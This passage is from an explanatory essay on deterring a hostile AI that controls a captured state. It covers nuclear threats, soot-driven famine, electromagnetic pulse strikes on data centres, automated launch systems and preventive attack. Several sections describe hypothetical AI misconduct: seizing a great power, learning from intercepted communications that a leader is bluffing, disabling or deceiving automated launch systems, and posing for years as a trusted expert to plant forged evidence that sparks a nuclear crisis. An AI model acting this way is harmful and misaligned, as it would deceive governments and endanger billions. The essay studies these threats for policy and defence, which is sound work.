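Weiner describes a compromise that many American writers and religious leaders settled on in the 1980s. The United States could keep nuclear weapons and threaten to use them, but it should use them only in self-defence, in proportion to the attack, and in ways that spared noncombatants as far as possible. Threats against cities are hard to reconcile with sparing noncombatants.

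In the 1960s, the theologian Paul Ramsey compared threatening civilians with nuclear weapons to tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Drivers would be much more careful, but he argued that using innocent people as hostages is wrong even if it works and nobody gets hurt.

The objection is stronger when an AI rules the hostages, because they did not choose the AI and may have no way to remove it. Some of them might be trying to sabotage it, in which case a strike on their cities would also kill the outside states' most useful allies. And the threat may achieve nothing if the AI doesn't care about the hostages, whereas the drivers in Ramsey's analogy care enough about the babies to slow down.

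The main reply is that the threat may prevent something much worse. In a 1978 article, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, if forming it makes a terrible outcome much less likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI will kill all eight billion people on Earth. A threat to kill 100 million people in the captured state cuts this to 5 per cent, but carries a 1 per cent chance that someone will have to act on it. On average, the threat then saves 400 million lives and causes one million deaths. But if it only cuts the risk from 10 to 9.99 per cent, it saves 800,000 lives on average, fewer than the million deaths it causes.

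On this reasoning, the moral case for threatening cities depends largely on whether the AI needs or values the people in them. If it does not, even someone who judges actions purely by their results would find the threat hard to defend. Others would not judge the threat by its results at all. Weiner notes that Pope Francis declared even possessing nuclear weapons immoral.

Weiner also doubts that anyone can know the risk of having to act on the threat. She thinks luck has played a large part in avoiding nuclear war so far. In 1961, for instance, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped hydrogen bombs that she thinks probably should have exploded. She rejects the idea that deterrence is a necessary evil, and says states have chosen it, mostly without asking their citizens. The argument from necessity is stronger for deterring an AI that will not negotiate than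 it was for deterring the Soviet Union, but it still requires governments to have looked for alternatives.

A leader could try to escape the dilemma by bluffing, threatening a launch they don't intend to order. But the bluff would still require crews to train for a real launch and someone to write the orders. An AI that had penetrated the government's communications might also learn that the leader would never fire.

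### Smoke from burning cities

A large strike could harm the country that launched it even if nobody fired back. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and damage harvests around the world for years. The climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon called this "self-assured destruction" in 2012.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that five million tonnes of soot from a war between India and Pakistan would cause about 250 million deaths from famine. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 million tonnes and kill more than five billion people. The smaller war was modelled with 100 fairly low-yield warheads, fewer than one missile submarine can carry. These estimates are disputed. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos modelled the fires from a regional war and found that much less soot would rise high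 enough to affect the climate.

If the higher estimates are right, the prospect of famine would make outside leaders less willing to retaliate, but famine would do little harm to an automated AI. Much of the suffering would also fall on countries that had no part in the war. Strikes on isolated data centres would damage the climate much less, because most of the soot would come from cities.

### Strikes on the AI's infrastructure

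Strikes on data centres, power stations and chip plants would threaten what the AI needs and could kill fewer people than strikes on cities. Outside states could attack some of these targets with conventional missiles or sabotage, which would make the threat easier to believe. They could also disable chip plants on their own territory before the AI could seize them.

If a conventional strike on isolated data centres had only a 30 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear reply, the expected damage to the state that launched it would fall from 81 to 27 in the earlier example. The strike would then be worthwhile for a leader who otherwise expected to lose everything and thought it would prevent half of that loss. The expected damage would still far exceed the harm from giving in to a small demand, so choosing isolated targets does not solve the problem of slow expansion.

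However, the chance of a nuclear reply might not fall that much. A president might accept the loss of a data centre more readily than the loss of a city, but an AI might more readily accept losing the city. An AI that places more value on its computers should be easier to deter, but it might also respond more violently if someone carried out the threat. A strike on power stations that killed few people on the first day could kill many more through the blackout that followed.

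### Vermeer's study of electromagnetic pulse

A state could try to disable many of these targets at once by detonating nuclear weapons high above them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines this as a last resort against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice, and concludes that the method may not be viable.

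The part of the pulse most likely to damage electronics is very fast and induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. At its strongest it reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. Above a certain yield, a bigger bomb does not make the pulse much stronger. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the field to about a tenth, which would leave 50 volts across the same antenna. Many data centres have some protection of this kind, but only a real pulse would show how much equipment would survive.

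A single burst can affect more than a million square km, but the field is above three quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000 square km. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attacker would also have to space out the detonations, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the next pulse. These estimates are much less encouraging than Delaney's suggestion that a few detonations might set AI back by years, at least if the aim is to destroy the computers. Long power lines are more vulnerable, so a few bursts might still cause a very long blackout.

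Vermeer lists four things that would have to be true for the method to make sense:

1. The pulse would have to damage enough of the equipment the AI depends on.
2. The attacker would need enough suitable weapons and missiles.
3. The pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover first.
4. Other nuclear states would have to refrain from retaliating, although the attack would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

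An AI concentrated in one country changes most of these conditions. The outside states would keep their own power grids and computers, so the third condition would be easier to meet. They would need fewer weapons, because one burst could cover a cluster of data centres within a radius of about 180 km. They could also warn each other that the missiles were meant for the captured state, though a burst near a border would also damage neighbouring states.

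An outside state that carried out its threat would risk nuclear retaliation, because the AI would control an arsenal of its own. An electromagnetic pulse attack could black out American hospitals but still leave the missile force able to reply, because the US military has standards for shielding its most important command facilities against such a pulse.

Vermeer thinks that if a global effect is unnecessary and the targets are known, less destructive measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better. That is sensible advice for a government dealing with data centres on its own territory. But outside states would need saboteurs, a cyberattack or missiles to cut the captured state's power, and the AI would have an army to protect the power stations.

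Outside states might also want to cut the captured state off from the internet, to stop the AI copying itself abroad. Vermeer finds that shutting down the whole internet would be extremely difficult, partly because there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Isolating one country would be easier, but satellites and land links would remain. If the AI held the United States, it would also control nine of the twelve organisations that run the root of the internet's address system. If copies of the AI were already running elsewhere, outside states would face the global problem Vermeer describes as well as a hostile great power.

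### Letting a machine decide

A state can also make a threat believable by removing the human who might lose courage. Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system might work the same way.

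Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three experiments in Britain. Participants first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. The members of parliament (MPs) in the third experiment read both versions of the nuclear threat, in random order.

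| Participants | Effect of automation on the estimated chance that Russia would fire | Effect of automation on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear effect |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear effect | Support for defiance about 9 points lower |

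Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. After the vague warning, 35 per cent of participants in the first experiment thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Automation made MPs more willing to back down, even though it didn't make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have found it easier to justify giving in to a machine. Both explanations depend on the target being human. An AI would have no voters to satisfy, and it might try to find out how the automated system worked. If it found a flaw, it could disable the system or feed it false data, and the threat would no longer deter it.

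The experiments are more directly relevant to threats made by the captured state. They tested an aggressor warning other countries not to help its victim, as the AI might do after invading a neighbour. The captured state's nuclear forces would in effect already be under a machine's control, so outside leaders might find its threats especially frightening even if it had not built a separate automatic system.

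Automation would also do little against slow expansion. The imaginary Russian system reacted to missile launches and aircraft, which sensors can detect. It is hard to write a rule for when an AI has gained too much economic or political power, and harder to trust a computer to start a nuclear war over it.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. An automated system might have launched. If each side's system had a 1 per cent chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 20 years would be about one in three. Hackers could add to the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of war games in which players could exploit a weakness in their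 opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) warns that states may be tempted to automate nuclear launch. Outside states facing a superior AI would be more tempted than most.

### Attacking before the deterrent is gone

A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to use it early. Suppose the AI has a probability *p* of disarming the country within five years and then taking everything, a loss of 100. If an all-out nuclear attack today would bring retaliation that inflicts a loss of 90, attacking would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 90 per cent, even if the attack were certain to stop the AI.

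A limited attack looks more attractive. Suppose a conventional strike on data centres has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the AI and a one in three chance of provoking the same nuclear reply. On average, it would prevent a loss of 60 × *p* and cause a loss of 30, so the government should attack once *p* is above 50 per cent. Leaders are more likely to carry out smaller strikes, which makes those strikes better threats but also makes preventive war more likely.

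States have usually rejected preventive attacks on nuclear powers. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could have replied with nuclear weapons, whereas a captured great power could. But no government has faced a rival it expected to become permanently unbeatable within a few years. Weiner points out that people tend to take very risky gambles to avoid a loss, which would make an early attack more likely than the calculation suggests.

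The risk of an early attack would depend heavily on estimates of *p*, which could be badly wrong because software progress is hard to observe. Governments could lower *p* by sending more submarines to sea or protecting their command networks, and a country that expects to survive the next few years has less reason to attack early. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar for the United States: concentrating on resilience and on countering AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

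### Retaliation against the wrong state

The outside states might also fire at each other. Panda argues that an AI that pays for its own computing and belongs to no government could provoke a nuclear war without touching any nuclear system. It might hire a militia to start fighting on a disputed border between two nuclear states, or send one of them forged messages in the other's name. If the two states were trying to regulate the computers it ran on, it might start a crisis to distract them.

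In Panda's most detailed example, the AI uses an account to pose for years as an independent expert on one country's missiles. Journalists quote the account, and a rival's intelligence service comes to rely on it because it has never been wrong. During a crisis, the account publishes false evidence that the first country has moved warheads to a forward base, and the rival raises its alert level. Panda admits that this assumes the rival has no AI good enough to expose the fraud.

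A captured state could do all this with the money, spies and satellites of a great power. But governments that knew about the AI would be suspicious of any evidence that set them against each other. They might also mistake a real attack by one outside state for the AI's work. Panda raises the opposite danger, that a state which detected an AI's activity in a crisis might blame its human adversary.

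RAND has run exercises in which players had to respond to a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. The players learned only in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. Real leaders might have to decide whether to retaliate before they knew who had attacked.

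An incident between the United States and China bears on part of Panda's argument. In September 2026 CNN reported that false intelligence produced with AI had nearly led American forces to seize a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as an official intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

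Nothing suggests that the AI wanted a conflict. Biddle (*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026) stresses that it was working under direct human supervision, and argues that people worried about rogue AI are neglecting this more immediate danger. The account also rests on anonymous sources, and boarding a ship would have been far short of nuclear war. So the incident is not an example of what Panda describes, and it provides no evidence about whether nuclear threats deter an AI. It does make one step of Panda's argument more plausible, since a false report in a familiar format was enough to send one nuclear state's forces towards another's ship. An AI that wanted this to happen could have made the report much harder to check.

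AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also argues that the danger lies mainly in human decisions and that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war any time soon. That may be right about today's systems, but it is less reassuring about an AI that already runs a great power.

The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals for a hotline between the US and China for incidents involving autonomous AI. A hotline could help the outside states check whether a message or an attack was genuine. They would need separate lines to each other, set up in advance, that the captured state could not read or imitate.
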